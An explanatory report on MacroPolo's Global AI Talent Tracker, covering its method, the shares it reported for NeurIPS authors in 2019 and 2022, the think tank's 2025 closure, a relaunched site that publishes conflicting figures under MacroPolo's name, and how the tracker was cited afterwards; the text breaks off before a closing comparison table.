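# The closure of MacroPolo and what became of its AI talent data

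## What MacroPolo's AI talent tracker measured

MacroPolo was the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute, a non-partisan organization in Chicago that works on US-China relations. Henry Paulson, a former US Treasury secretary, founded the institute in 2011. Its vice chairman, Evan Feigenbaum, announced the think tank in the institute's *Introducing MacroPolo* (2017) as a digital platform that would "decode China's economic arrival". MacroPolo's first products were a timeline and policy library of Chinese economic reforms, a database of Chinese firms that might invest in America, and a blog. By 2020 MacroPolo's staff also covered technology and preferred interactive maps, indices and databases to long papers. MacroPolo closed in 2025.

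The Global AI Talent Tracker was MacroPolo's study of where leading AI researchers come from, where they trained and where they work. Matt Sheehan, then a fellow at MacroPolo, wrote the first edition with Ishan Banerjee, and the Paulson Institute (2020) released it on June 9, 2020. The second and last edition followed in March 2024, with AJ Cortese and Ruihan Huang among its main authors. Damien Ma, MacroPolo's managing director, explained in *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, that an AI industry needs computing power, data and highly trained people, and that the team thought nobody had really looked at the people. This slightly exaggerated the gap, since MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the tracker, cites an even earlier count by Jeffrey Ding of speakers at a 2017 conference. The tracker expanded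 the forerunner's scope from Chinese researchers to researchers from every country.

### From 175 papers to 675 people

Both editions draw their researchers only from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading annual AI research conference. For the December 2019 meeting, 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers, according to the original tracker page, as quoted in the blog post *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021). Reviewers accepted 1,428 of the papers, or 21.6 percent.

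*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes the rest of the procedure. The 2020 team drew 175 of the accepted papers at random and listed all 675 authors. They used LinkedIn and personal and academic websites to find where each person earned their first degree, went to graduate school, and worked or studied in 2019. For 2019, they recorded both the country where the person was and the country where their institution was headquartered. Graduate students stayed in the sample, so "working in the United States" includes people still studying for a doctorate there.

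MacroPolo called these authors "top-tier" and took them to be roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepted about one paper in five. But some researchers submit several papers and others never submit to NeurIPS, so nobody knows what fraction of the world's AI researchers the accepted authors are. It is safer to read "top 20 percent" as "people who got a paper into a selective conference".

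### Origin, workplace and retention

Three different percentages come out of these records, and people can loosely call any of them a country's "share" of AI talent.

The *origin share* is the percentage of sampled researchers who took their undergraduate degree in a given country. The *workplace share* is the percentage of sampled researchers who now work or study in a given country. The *retention rate* is the percentage of researchers originating in a country who now work there. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, a set of pages on the 2022 data, defines it as the proportion of domestic talent that stays in the home country. Because the retention rate counts only people who started out in the country, a country with few researchers can have a very high retention rate. Ma told Odd Lots that South Korea had kept 90 percent of its own researchers.

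MacroPolo also published a stay rate for graduates. *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the analysis that accompanied the first edition, reported that 88 percent of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work, and 10 percent went back to China. This rate doesn't measure retention, because it leaves out everyone who never left China for graduate school. The equivalent figure in the 2019 forerunner was 78 percent, based on 14 people, 11 of whom had stayed. MacroPolo gave it a margin of 22 points either way.

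In the 2019 data, 29 percent of the sampled authors had Chinese first degrees, and about 56 percent of those were in the United States. Chinese-educated researchers in America therefore made up about 16 percent of the whole sample (0.29 × 0.56 = 0.162). The figures for US institutions give about the same result, since 59 percent of the sampled authors were at US institutions and 27 percent of those had Chinese first degrees (0.59 × 0.27 ≈ 0.16).

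Sixteen percent of 675 is about 108 people. Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the original dataset in 2025 and counted 100 at US-headquartered institutions, or 14.8 percent. Rounding can't explain the whole difference. Most likely, the team could not trace some authors' first degrees and left those authors out of the percentages but kept them in the 675. Whatever the cause, the published shares are accurate only to within a point or two.

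Researchers can be counted as "in the United States" by where they work or by where their employer has its headquarters. A Chinese graduate at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing is in China by the first measure and in the United States by the second. The 2019 forerunner used headquarters throughout. The 2020 analysis used headquarters for the makeup of the American workforce and location for where Chinese-educated researchers had ended up. For the Chinese-educated group, the choice made little difference. By location, 34 percent were in China and 56 percent in the United States, while Sheehan and Zhuang, who go by institution, give 37 and 56 percent. The choice matters much more in Europe, because a count by headquarters assigns employees of American companies there to the United States. According to MacroPolo's regional pages, these employees, at places like Google DeepMind in London or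 Google's lab in Zurich, are most of the top-tier researchers in Europe who work outside universities.

MacroPolo estimated in 2020 that America would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers if Washington revoked the visas and immigration status of every researcher of Chinese origin and all of them went home. That is a share of the top-tier researchers in America. Coincidentally, 29 percent of the worldwide sample had studied in China.

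### What changed in the 2024 edition

MacroPolo's second edition, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), is labeled a "2023 update" but covers authors at the December 2022 NeurIPS conference. The Paulson Institute's release, *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest AI* (2024), came out on March 6, 2024. By the 2022 conference, NeurIPS had grown to 2,671 accepted papers, 25.6 percent of submissions, so the "top 20 percent" had become slightly less selective.

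The new edition also reported on an elite tier, the "top 2 percent". Ma explained on Odd Lots that these are the authors the conference chose to give oral presentations, an honor only about 2 percent receive. The table gives the main figures for both tiers and the group each percentage is a share of.

| What the figure counts | Percentage of whom | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | All top-tier authors | 29% | 47% |
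| First degree in the US | All top-tier authors | 20% | 18% |
| At US institutions | All top-tier authors | 59% | 42% |
| At Chinese institutions | All top-tier authors | 11% | 28% |
| First degree in China | Top-tier authors at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| First degree in the US | Top-tier authors at US institutions | 31% | 37% |
| First degree in China | Elite authors | 10% | 26% |
| First degree in the US | Elite authors | 35% | 28% |
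| Working in the US | Elite authors | 65% | 57% |

The published figures agree. The tracker page puts researchers of Chinese and American origin together at 75 percent of top-tier talent in US institutions in 2022, up from 58 percent in 2019. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.*, a reprint of a New York Times story from March 2024, splits the 75 percent into 38 and 37 percent and the 58 percent into 27 and 31 percent. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024) gives the 28 percent working in China. *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who’s Powering AI?* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, gives the 2019 numbers for the elite tier, but it describes changes in percentage points as "percent", so a rise from 10 to 26 percent becomes "16 percent".

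According to the 2024 page, 42 percent of top-tier researchers work outside the country of their first degree, "down 13 percentage points from 2019". That implies 55 percent for 2019, slightly more than the 53 percent in the 2020 analysis, but the drop is large on either figure.

In March 2024, the Times reported that China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers, while MIT Technology Review put the share at a little over a quarter. Both are right. They used China's share of researchers by origin, but the Times used the figure for the top tier and MIT Technology Review used the figure for the elite group.

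In 2022, US institutions had 42 percent of the authors, and 38 percent of those had Chinese first degrees. Multiplying the shares as in the 2019 example shows that Chinese-educated researchers at US institutions made up 16 percent of the whole sample, the same as in 2019. Their share within US institutions grew because the other groups there shrank as a share of the sample. American-educated researchers at US institutions fell from about 18 percent of the sample to about 16, and those educated in other countries, such as India and the European states, fell from about 25 percent to about 10. If the published shares are comparable across the two editions, this last group accounted for most of the 17-point fall in the US workplace share.

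China's retention also rose, though Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2024 edition gives no figure for it. The published shares allow an estimate. If 47 percent of the sample were Chinese-educated, and 16 percent were both Chinese-educated and at US institutions, then about a third of Chinese-educated researchers were at US institutions in 2022, down from 56 percent in 2019. Since 28 percent of the sample were at Chinese institutions, at most 60 percent of Chinese-educated researchers can have been there (28 divided by 47).

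Why it rose is less clear. Huang, one of the edition's lead authors, pointed MIT Technology Review to the expansion of AI programs at Chinese universities, about 2,000 of them, and to a domestic industry that could hire the graduates. The jobs are a plausible cause, but the new degrees are less so, because the programs date from 2018 and the first four-year students were only graduating in 2022, when most researchers with accepted papers would have been well into a doctorate or past it. Ma was more cautious, telling Odd Lots that the pandemic had distorted the period and that another edition might make the pattern clearer.

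A country's share can fall while its number of researchers grows, and that seems to have happened in the United States. The conference accepted 87 percent more papers in 2022 than in 2019. If the number of authors per paper held steady, 42 percent of the 2022 group is about a third more people than 59 percent of the 2019 group. That growth would weaken ITIF's interpretation of the fall in the US workplace share as a sign that America is becoming a less attractive place to work.

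### What a count of conference authors misses

The tracker's main weakness was its reliance on one conference, which MacroPolo acknowledged from the start. In its 2019 notes, it called a single conference "necessarily incomplete" and promised other measures, such as citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests, but both editions used NeurIPS alone. Using one conference makes the years comparable, which is the reason the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a successor study from September 2026, gives for doing the same. With only one conference, though, the data cannot separate real growth in talent from a change in who submits, so some of the rise from 29 to 47 percent may be due to Chinese laboratories sending more of their work to NeurIPS.

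The sample also contains only people who publish. It leaves out engineers who train commercial models but write no papers, however skilled they are, and researchers whose employers keep results secret. Ma acknowledged this limit on the podcast, saying "we don't pretend that this is comprehensive".

The sample size also limits the tracker's precision. If the 675 authors were independent draws, the 29 percent for China would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. They are not independent, because the team drew papers and included every author on each one, and co-authors tend to share a university and often a nationality. Treating each paper as a single draw gives a margin closer to 7 points. The rise in China's origin share to 47 percent is well outside that margin. But the data can't establish that Chinese researchers outnumbered Americans at US institutions in 2022, because the gap was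 only 38 percent to 37 and even a sample of several thousand would be too small to confirm it. Estimates for smaller places rest on very few people. MacroPolo warned that the whole Middle East came to fewer than 35 people in the 2022 sample, but still charted their origins by country.

Using the country of a first degree to stand for nationality causes a different kind of error, which a bigger sample would not fix. MacroPolo counted a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio as American. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* had tried to reduce the problem by using the location of a researcher's high school where the team could find it, but according to its notes, the method may still undercount Chinese authors. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a survey of AI researchers' views on immigration, cites an estimate by Zwetsloot and colleagues that, in their own sample of AI talent, taking the country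 of the first degree for citizenship could be wrong in up to 20 percent of cases. Sheehan and Zhuang call the first-degree measure "a rough proxy for country of origin". Press accounts were less careful. Within a few paragraphs, the Times story moves from "educated in China", which is what MacroPolo recorded, to "originally from China" and then "Chinese-born", which it did not record.

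## When and why MacroPolo closed, and what happened to its people and website

MacroPolo closed about a year after releasing the 2024 edition, which was its last. The team's farewell note on its website is undated, and neither MacroPolo nor the Paulson Institute seems to have published a dated announcement. The evidence suggests it closed in early 2025, most likely between February 5 and March 10.

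Those two dates come from saved copies of web pages. On February 5, 2025, MacroPolo's *Damien Ma*, a staff biography at the original address, macropolo.org, still listed Ma as managing director and carried no farewell note. By March 10, the note appeared above MacroPolo's *Johanna Costigan*, the biography of its senior editor, at a second address, archivemacropolo.org. Ma's job title is weak evidence that MacroPolo was still operating on February 5, because Costigan's biography stayed in the present tense even under the note. The absence of the note is better evidence, though the team may have posted it at one address before the other, and work may have stopped some weeks before anyone announced it.

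Later accounts also date the closure to 2025. Ma, who founded MacroPolo, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment study of September 2026 that it "ceased operations in 2025". *Damien Ma*, a biography from Gavekal, an investment research firm he advises, gives MacroPolo's years as 2017 to 2025. The farewell note begins "After eight years", which also fits 2025 better than 2024. The Paulson Institute announced MacroPolo's launch on June 29, 2017, about seven years and eight months before March 2025.

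The MacroPolo Archive, a site now at the second address, shows the year 2024. MacroPolo seems unlikely to have closed that year, because it was still uploading staff biographies in October, including *Damien Ma* (2024), *AJ Cortese* (2024) and one for Costigan. But it may have been shrinking by then, since two of its staff took other jobs in the second half of the year.

### The only stated reason

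In the farewell note, the only reason MacroPolo's team gave for closing was that the Paulson Institute would "focus its independent research on supporting its programs" while it broadened its scope. The team hoped its past work would have "a long shelf life" and directed readers to the institute's website for future research.

Costigan, for example, became associate director of research at the Paulson Institute, where she writes about biodiversity, green finance and conservation and helps the executive director diversify the institute's work. The institute already listed her in that job on December 3, 2024, so at least one person had moved from MacroPolo to program research before the note appeared.

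MacroPolo's own agenda was much wider. Its final About page described research organized around deglobalization, decarbonization, debt and demographics, covering politics, technology and energy in economies well beyond China, as well as the industrial revival of the American Midwest. A count of AI conference authors does not obviously fit a program on conservation and green finance, so the stated reason is believable.

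It doesn't explain why the institute changed course. No public records cover MacroPolo's finances at the time or show political pressure on the institute over its work on China, so there are no grounds for naming either as a cause.

### Where the staff went

Ma first took advisory work. The Aspen Institute's biography *Damien Ma* says that, besides his role at Gavekal, he became a senior adviser at Aurora Macro Strategies, a macroeconomic and geopolitical advisory firm. It describes him as MacroPolo's managing director "until recently". Neither biography is dated, so it is unclear which role came first. He also taught at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, as he had while running MacroPolo.

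On December 3, 2025, Damien Ma became director of Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's research center for East Asia, with a base in Singapore. Evan Feigenbaum, by then Carnegie's vice president for studies, welcomed him in Carnegie's *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025). Feigenbaum had announced MacroPolo's launch for the Paulson Institute in 2017. Ma was still director in October 2026, when he spoke about AI researchers in *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the National Committee on United States-China Relations.

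Matt Sheehan, the lead author of the tracker's first edition, had left MacroPolo before it closed. By the end of 2025, he and Ma, MacroPolo's founder, were both at Carnegie. The study in which Sheehan and Zhuang returned to the 2020 dataset came out on the same day as Ma's appointment.

Houze Song, who led MacroPolo's research on the Chinese economy, also left before it closed. According to 22V Research's *Houze Song*, he has been the firm's director of China research since August 2024, after nearly 11 years at the Paulson Institute.

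The later careers of the 2024 edition's main authors are harder to trace. In October 2024, AJ Cortese was a senior research associate and was studying for an MBA at the University of Chicago. Ruihan Huang was also a senior research associate and, according to MacroPolo's *Ruihan Huang*, mostly studied Chinese elite politics and regulation. No later post has been found for either of them, for Annie Inacker, the director who ran MacroPolo's operations, or for two junior colleagues, Amy Ouyang and Yuxi Yuan. Some of them may have stayed at the institute, as Costigan did, but there is no evidence either way.

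### Two web addresses

MacroPolo had published its work at macropolo.org. When it closed, the team wrote that the website was "now archived", and a frozen copy with the farewell note was available at archivemacropolo.org. The copy's About page was still intact on January 1, 2026, and a MacroPolo profile of Morningside Group, one of the investors in its material on Chinese private equity, was intact on January 5. The archive address therefore held genuine MacroPolo work for almost ten months at least.

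By April 30, 2026, someone had replaced the material on MacroPolo's website. The earliest known copy of the new material is the MacroPolo Archive's methods page, *AI Research Talent Data*. There is no documentation of how the replacement happened or whether the web address changed owners.

The current state of macropolo.org is also unclear. The Carnegie study still linked to the tracker there in September 2026, but that does not prove the tracker was still online.

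There is no sign that MacroPolo ever released its raw data, a list of sampled authors with each person's degrees and employer. It published charts, percentages and a description of its method. The records for the first edition survived, since Sheehan and Zhuang could go back to them. The records for the second probably survived too. Ma's Carnegie study puts China's retention rate for 2022 at 57 percent, a figure missing from the 2024 edition, and the easiest way to calculate it would be from the original records.

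The safest sources for the published text are copies of macropolo.org saved before the closure, such as a November 2024 copy of MacroPolo's 2020 article, and copies of archivemacropolo.org saved on or before January 5, 2026. Anyone who follows an older citation to archivemacropolo.org today may find different text from what the citing author read.

### The relaunched site against the originals

The relaunched archive site has two incompatible descriptions. The About page, in a copy from May 2026, describes the MacroPolo Archive as a home for old research that publishes no new analysis. The home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, in a copy from November 2026, describes it as "an independent research platform" that continues to produce analysis. The second description fits the contents better, since the home page advertises an article on European watermarking rules for AI-generated content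 that treats the compliance deadlines as already in force. Both pages use "our" for MacroPolo's past work, but neither names the site's operator.

One article on the relaunched site differs substantially from MacroPolo's original. *America's Big Lead in AI Research Is Built on Importing Researchers* is dated June 9, 2020, with a line at the bottom naming MacroPolo as the original publisher. MacroPolo did publish an article with nearly the same title that day, but it used data on authors from NeurIPS 2019. The relaunched version uses "4,622 researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024", a conference held four and a half years after the article's date. It also reports a fall in Chinese enrollment in American graduate programs between 2019 and 2023.

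The argument also differs. MacroPolo's original article calculated what would happen if Washington rescinded the visas of various groups. Sending home all international students, for example, would have cut America's pool of top-tier researchers by nearly 20 percent. The article ended with a warning about such policies but listed no recommendations. The relaunched article recommends, among other things, automatic work authorization for people who finish relevant doctorates in the United States and ending the H-1B work visa lottery.

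The names at the top are Joy Dantong Ma, Matt Sheehan and Remco Zwetsloot, all real researchers, but the list leaves out Ishan Banerjee, who wrote the first edition of the tracker with Sheehan. The About page also asks readers to cite articles under their original publication dates. Anyone who does so here will attribute figures about 2024 to an article from 2020.

The table compares the relaunched site's current figures with MacroPolo's. The two estimates for 2022 come from MacroPolo's published shares.

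| What the figure counts | MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo, NeurIPS 2022 | Relaunched site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with first degrees from China | 29% | 47% | 38% (tracker page), 47% (home page) |
| Authors with first degrees from the US | 20% | 18% | 24% |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 59% |
| Chinese-educated authors working in the US | 56% | About a third (estimate) | 72% |
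| Chinese-educated authors working in China | 34% | At most 60% (estimate) | 11% |

The retention rates in the last row are the furthest apart. According to the relaunched tracker page, the MacroPolo Archive's *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, only 11 percent of Chinese-educated researchers work in China, "down from 16% in 2019". MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34 percent. Newer data cannot explain the difference between 16 and 34 percent, because both figures are for 2019. The relaunched page also reports a fall in retention, which is wrong if Ma's Carnegie study is right that retention rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025.

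The 11 percent figure looks even less likely given MacroPolo's finding that 28 percent of all authors were at Chinese institutions in 2022. If 38 percent of the authors studied in China and 11 percent of those stayed, Chinese-educated researchers in China would be only about 4 percent of the sample. For the 4 and 28 percent figures to both hold at around the same time, about six in seven researchers at Chinese institutions would need a first degree from another country.

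The relaunched site's figure may be a workplace share mistaken for a retention rate. China's workplace share in MacroPolo's 2019 sample was also 11 percent. This is only a guess, and the match could be a coincidence.

The relaunched tracker page has a similar problem with the share of top researchers who work in the United States. It shows that share rising from 51 percent in 2017 to 59 percent, which was MacroPolo's figure for 2019. A reader would conclude that the share is growing, but MacroPolo's last edition showed a steep drop.

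Some of the figures also conflict with each other. According to the tracker page, 72 percent of all Chinese-educated researchers work in the United States. In one passage, the MacroPolo Archive's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing* (2024) applies the 72 percent only to those who leave China. If 11 percent stay, 64 percent of the whole group would be in the United States (0.72 × 0.89 = 0.64). According to the same article, China overtook the United States as a source of researchers "for the first time in 2022", but MacroPolo already had China ahead in 2019.

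According to the relaunched tracker page, the sample includes everyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2024, the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) or the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Yet the page lists 9,087 accepted papers and only 4,622 authors, or about one author for every two papers, which is strangely few. MacroPolo's first sample had 3.9 authors per paper, and the Carnegie Endowment reports 25,677 authors on the 5,823 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 4.4 per paper.

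The gap seems too large for two factors to explain, namely that many researchers write several papers and that the relaunched site excludes "purely industry authors where possible". Even if the 4,622 people came from NeurIPS 2024 alone, as the site implies elsewhere, there would be only 1.3 authors per paper. Excluding industry authors would also make the results a poor continuation of MacroPolo's series, in which Google was the leading institution in 2022. Other pages on the site give different totals, with more than 15,000 researchers tracked on the methods page and more than 2,700 on the About page. The methods page's text offers no dataset for checking the figures.

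This evidence does not show who rewrote the material or why. But it means the relaunched site's figures cannot be used as MacroPolo's data, even where they match a number MacroPolo published.

The relaunched site's "Version 3.0" tracker is also easy to confuse with Ma's study for Carnegie China, which is labeled "AI Talent v3.0". The two have no visible connection, and they differ on the most basic figure, the share of top researchers with first degrees from China. The tracker puts it at 38 percent, while the Carnegie study, using NeurIPS 2025 alone, found 57 percent.

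## How the tracker was cited after MacroPolo closed

Journalists, policy writers and academics kept citing the Global AI Talent Tracker after MacroPolo closed. Some gave the year of the data, while others presented 2022 figures as current or confused one of the tracker's percentages with another. From June 2026, figures that match the relaunched archive site also appeared under MacroPolo's name.

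### Citations that give the year

The Asian press repeatedly cited MacroPolo's finding that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions had first degrees from China. The Vietnamese news site VnExpress carried it on February 21, 2025, around the time MacroPolo was closing. *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* (Ngo, 2025) gave the share as 27 percent in 2019 and 38 percent in 2022, and explained that MacroPolo had counted authors at NeurIPS. A Nikkei Asia report on the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, republished by KrASIA, also used the 38 percent figure, credited it to the Paulson Institute and dated it to 2022.

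Citations that give the year can still contain mistakes. Ngo opens by stressing that Chinese universities supplied more of these researchers than American ones did, but the one-point gap was too small to establish from the sample. Ngo also credits "a 2022 MacroPolo study" with finding that 80 percent of foreigners who earn doctorates in the United States stay to work. That study is probably the 2024 edition, which uses data from 2022.

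The New York Times used the older edition in November 2025. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan, began with the 2020 study's estimate that Chinese researchers made up nearly a third of the world's top AI talent. It then cited the follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang for the Carnegie Endowment, which found that 87 of the 100 Chinese researchers at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions. The older data were useful here because finding out who stayed requires a list of who was there at the start. Metz and Tan write of researchers "born and educated in China", though the data identify them by first degree, not birthplace. The Times story of 2024 also inferred birthplace from first degree.

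### Old figures in the present tense

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, a January 2026 paper on the place of poorer countries in AI governance, cites "MacroPolo, 2023" for an estimate that "42% of top-tier AI research migrates abroad". In MacroPolo's data, 42% is the share of NeurIPS 2022 authors working abroad, not a share of research. The year in the citation probably comes from MacroPolo's own label, "2023 update".

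The paper uses the number to argue that AI talent is clustering in a few places at the expense of everyone else. MacroPolo had reported that the share of researchers working abroad had fallen since 2019, to 42 percent, but a reader who sees only "42%" in the present tense will not learn this. The argument about clustering may still be right, because much of the fall could come from Chinese researchers staying in China, which would not help a country in Africa or Latin America keep its own researchers.

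On July 13, 2026, the business and technology site Huxiu published *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI really overtaken America's?"), a commentary by the economist Xi Chunying on two charts that were spreading online. One chart showed China passing the United States by 2025 as the place where the most top AI researchers work. The other, from MacroPolo, showed that 47 percent of top AI talent had taken undergraduate degrees in China. Some people online had concluded that Chinese AI was now ahead across the board. Xi argued that the trends were real but did not support that conclusion.

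Xi doesn't mention that the 47 percent describes authors from 2022, and the figure looks current next to a chart that runs to 2025. The two charts also don't count the same people, since the first chart covers only each paper's first author. Xi calls the older MacroPolo chart the more authoritative of the two.

The old number understates China's position here, because the Carnegie edition puts the share of top researchers who come from China at 57 percent for 2025. The old figures for where researchers work are more misleading. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, which summarizes the Carnegie edition, the share of top researchers working in China rose by more than 13 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, enough to overtake the United States. MacroPolo's takeaway that America is the top destination is therefore wrong if repeated now without a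 year.

### One quantity taken for another

Xi also complained that many Chinese social media accounts left out the words "undergraduate degree" when they shared the 47 percent figure. Without those words, people can easily mistake it for the share of top researchers who work in China, which was 28 percent in the same data.

In India, the tracker's elite tier has been confused with its much larger top tier. According to an undated page on IndiaAI, a government portal, 12 percent of the world's "top" AI researchers took their undergraduate degrees in India, second to America's 35 percent. These are the first edition's figures for the elite tier. In the top tier, China and the United States were both well above 12 percent, so India could not have been second. ThePrint's *12 per cent of elite AI researchers come from India* avoids the error by keeping the word "elite". The IndiaAI page was still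 in circulation in June 2026, but it is weak evidence that governments still rely on the tracker, since it describes the 2020 edition and may date from then.

Business Standard's *Can India Retain Its AI Talent?* (February 20, 2025) lists a fall in the "share of top Indian AI researchers" from 12 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2022. The years and the starting figure match the tracker's elite tier, so MacroPolo is the likely source. The article cites the fall as evidence that AI talent is leaving India. If the figure is an origin share, it can't support that claim, because an Indian graduate who moves to California still counts toward India's share. The share falls when Indian graduates make up a smaller part of the conference, for example because the number of Chinese graduates grew faster. Emigration from India may well be high, but a retention rate would be needed to show it.

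The London newspaper City AM made a smaller slip, apparently with the same data. Its *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported that half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS 2025 "began their careers in China", up from 29 percent in 2019. The article cites The Economist, and the 29 percent matches MacroPolo's share of authors with first degrees from China. Many of those people went abroad for graduate school and have never held a job in China.

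### The NewsBytes figures

In June 2026, the Indian news site NewsBytes attributed to "MacroPolo's latest report" the claims that China produces 38 percent of the world's elite AI researchers and that 80 percent of India's elite AI researchers move to the United States. MacroPolo's last report was more than two years old by then, and the share of researchers it listed as coming from China was not 38 percent in either tier.

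NewsBytes's 38 percent figure appears on the "Version 3.0" tracker page of the relaunched MacroPolo Archive site. Its 80 percent figure appears in the site's rewritten article that carries the names of Ma and colleagues, where it describes Indian-educated researchers who now work in the United States. Judging by the matching numbers, the "latest report" was most likely the Version 3.0 tracker, perhaps read together with that article.

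The relaunched site is a much more likely source for the two figures than a garbled version of MacroPolo's own. MacroPolo did publish a figure of 38 percent, for the Chinese-educated share of researchers at US institutions, and Ngo credits it with a figure of 80 percent for foreigners with American doctorates. But a reporter who garbled these would have had to turn each one into exactly the claim made on the relaunched site. The phrase "latest report" also fits that site, which advertises an update with 2025 conference data.

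*Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers 2026), a policy white paper published a month later, cites the "MacroPolo Archive" and its "Global AI Talent Tracker 3.0" in the endnotes, with the web address and an access date of July 15, 2026. It repeats the site's sample size of 4,622 researchers and its figures of 38 percent for China's origin share, 11 percent for China's retention rate and 72 percent for Chinese-educated researchers in the United States.

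The descriptions of some of these figures changed again as they were repeated. Researchers "educated in China" became researchers who "were Chinese". The 72 percent at institutions in the United States became those at "American higher ed institutions", which would leave out everyone at Google or OpenAI. In a one-page summary of the paper, Myers attributes the 72 percent only to "one AI research tracker" and quotes the site's sentence about America employing 59 percent of elite researchers without naming the site. A reader with only the summary cannot trace either figure to its source.

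A third case followed in August, when *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), an academic paper, included a table comparing countries' AI talent. It credits "MacroPolo 2025" with the finding that 11 percent of elite Chinese-educated researchers work in China, down from 16 percent in 2019. The link to the relaunched site is again an inference, but a very strong one, because the site has both numbers and the conferences it lists fit the paper's description of a sample from 2024 and 2025. The 16 percent figure also conflicts with MacroPolo's own figure for 2019, so it cannot have come from the original tracker.

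The 11 percent retention figure is the most misleading number in these papers. Myers uses it to argue that China "faces issues with retention", but the Carnegie edition's rate for 2025 is 69 percent. The white paper's main proposal, a special immigration route for AI workers, doesn't depend on the 11 percent figure. But a policymaker who believes it will underestimate how strongly China competes for the same people.

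The site's numbers may also not come from a count of real people. According to the rewritten article, exactly 1,264 researchers studied in China and now work in the United States. Multiplying the site's sample by its rounded percentages gives 1,264.6 (4,622 × 0.38 × 0.72). A real count could have been anywhere from about 1,240 to 1,290 and still rounded to those percentages. The match could be luck, but it is what one would expect if someone had calculated the number of researchers from the percentages.

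### Why people still cite it

Nobody seems to have studied why the tracker stayed in use without a publisher, so the reasons given here are interpretation.

One reason the tracker was still cited is that its main finding is simple. "Almost half of the world's top AI researchers studied in China" fits in a headline or on a chart, and readers can understand it without knowing how NeurIPS works. It is also easy to repeat without the qualifications that make it accurate.

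Another is that writers had little to replace it with. The Economist's figures for NeurIPS 2025 were circulating by June 2026, but The Economist is a subscription magazine. The Carnegie Endowment published its free successor to the tracker only on September 23, 2026, after all the miscitations described here. In November 2026, *AI टैलेंट की जंग* ("The war for AI talent"), an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, took its figures on Chinese and Indian researchers from Carnegie's analysis of NeurIPS 2025. This is a small sign that Carnegie's numbers are displacing the old ones, but it is only one article, and older pages with MacroPolo's figures will remain online.

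The closure also left no one responsible for correcting mistakes. In 2024 a reporter with a question about the tracker could ask MacroPolo, but by 2026 the team had dispersed, and anyone searching for a newer version could land on the relaunched site, the MacroPolo Archive. Its home page lists The New York Times, Bloomberg and MIT Technology Review among those that have cited "our research". All three featured MacroPolo's work, but in 2024, before the site's current figures existed. A careful reader who looks up that coverage will find that it is real and may therefore trust the wrong dataset.

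### How to check a figure

The quickest way to check a figure attributed to MacroPolo's tracker is by its conference year. The tracker has data only for 2019 and 2022, so a figure for 2024 or 2025 comes from another source. The publication year is unreliable because the second edition has been cited as a study from 2022, 2023 and 2024.

The reader next needs to know the denominator, the group that the percentage is a share of. Several of the percentages in circulation have two meanings, so recognizing the number is not enough to tell what it measures.

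| Percentage | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Top-tier authors at Chinese institutions (MacroPolo, 2019) | Chinese-educated authors working in China (relaunched site) |
| 38% | Authors at US institutions with Chinese first degrees (MacroPolo, 2022) | All authors with Chinese first degrees (relaunched site) |
| 42% | Top-tier authors at US institutions (MacroPolo, 2022) | Top-tier authors working outside the country of their first degree (MacroPolo, 2022) |
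| 80% | Foreigners with US doctorates who stayed to work (Ngo, crediting MacroPolo) | Indian-educated authors working in the US (relaunched site) |

The publisher matters most for anything cited since early 2026. MacroPolo's name on a page doesn't establish who published it, because the relaunched site also credits MacroPolo with articles that contain new data, including the MacroPolo Archive's article on China's talent base. China's 2019 retention rate helps distinguish the two sources, since a figure of 34 percent goes back to MacroPolo's original work and a figure of 16 percent almost certainly goes back to the relaunched site.

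## Who measures the movement of AI researchers now

After MacroPolo closed, other groups took over parts of its work. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the Carnegie edition, the tracker's direct successor, on September 23, 2026. The Economist had rerun MacroPolo's method that March, and Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang had re-examined some of the people in the 2019 sample. Stanford University and Interface, a European think tank, track AI workers with other kinds of data. According to the studies of NeurIPS 2025, more top researchers now work in China than in the United States, but the United States draws far more of them from abroad.

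### The Carnegie edition

Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025, about 40 percent, from first degree to current employer. The exact number comes from *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of an article Ma wrote for The Washington Post. Researchers enter their own career histories on OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. Stan explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026) that Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process these histories and that people checked the results.

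The table puts their results next to MacroPolo's published figures and The Economist's.

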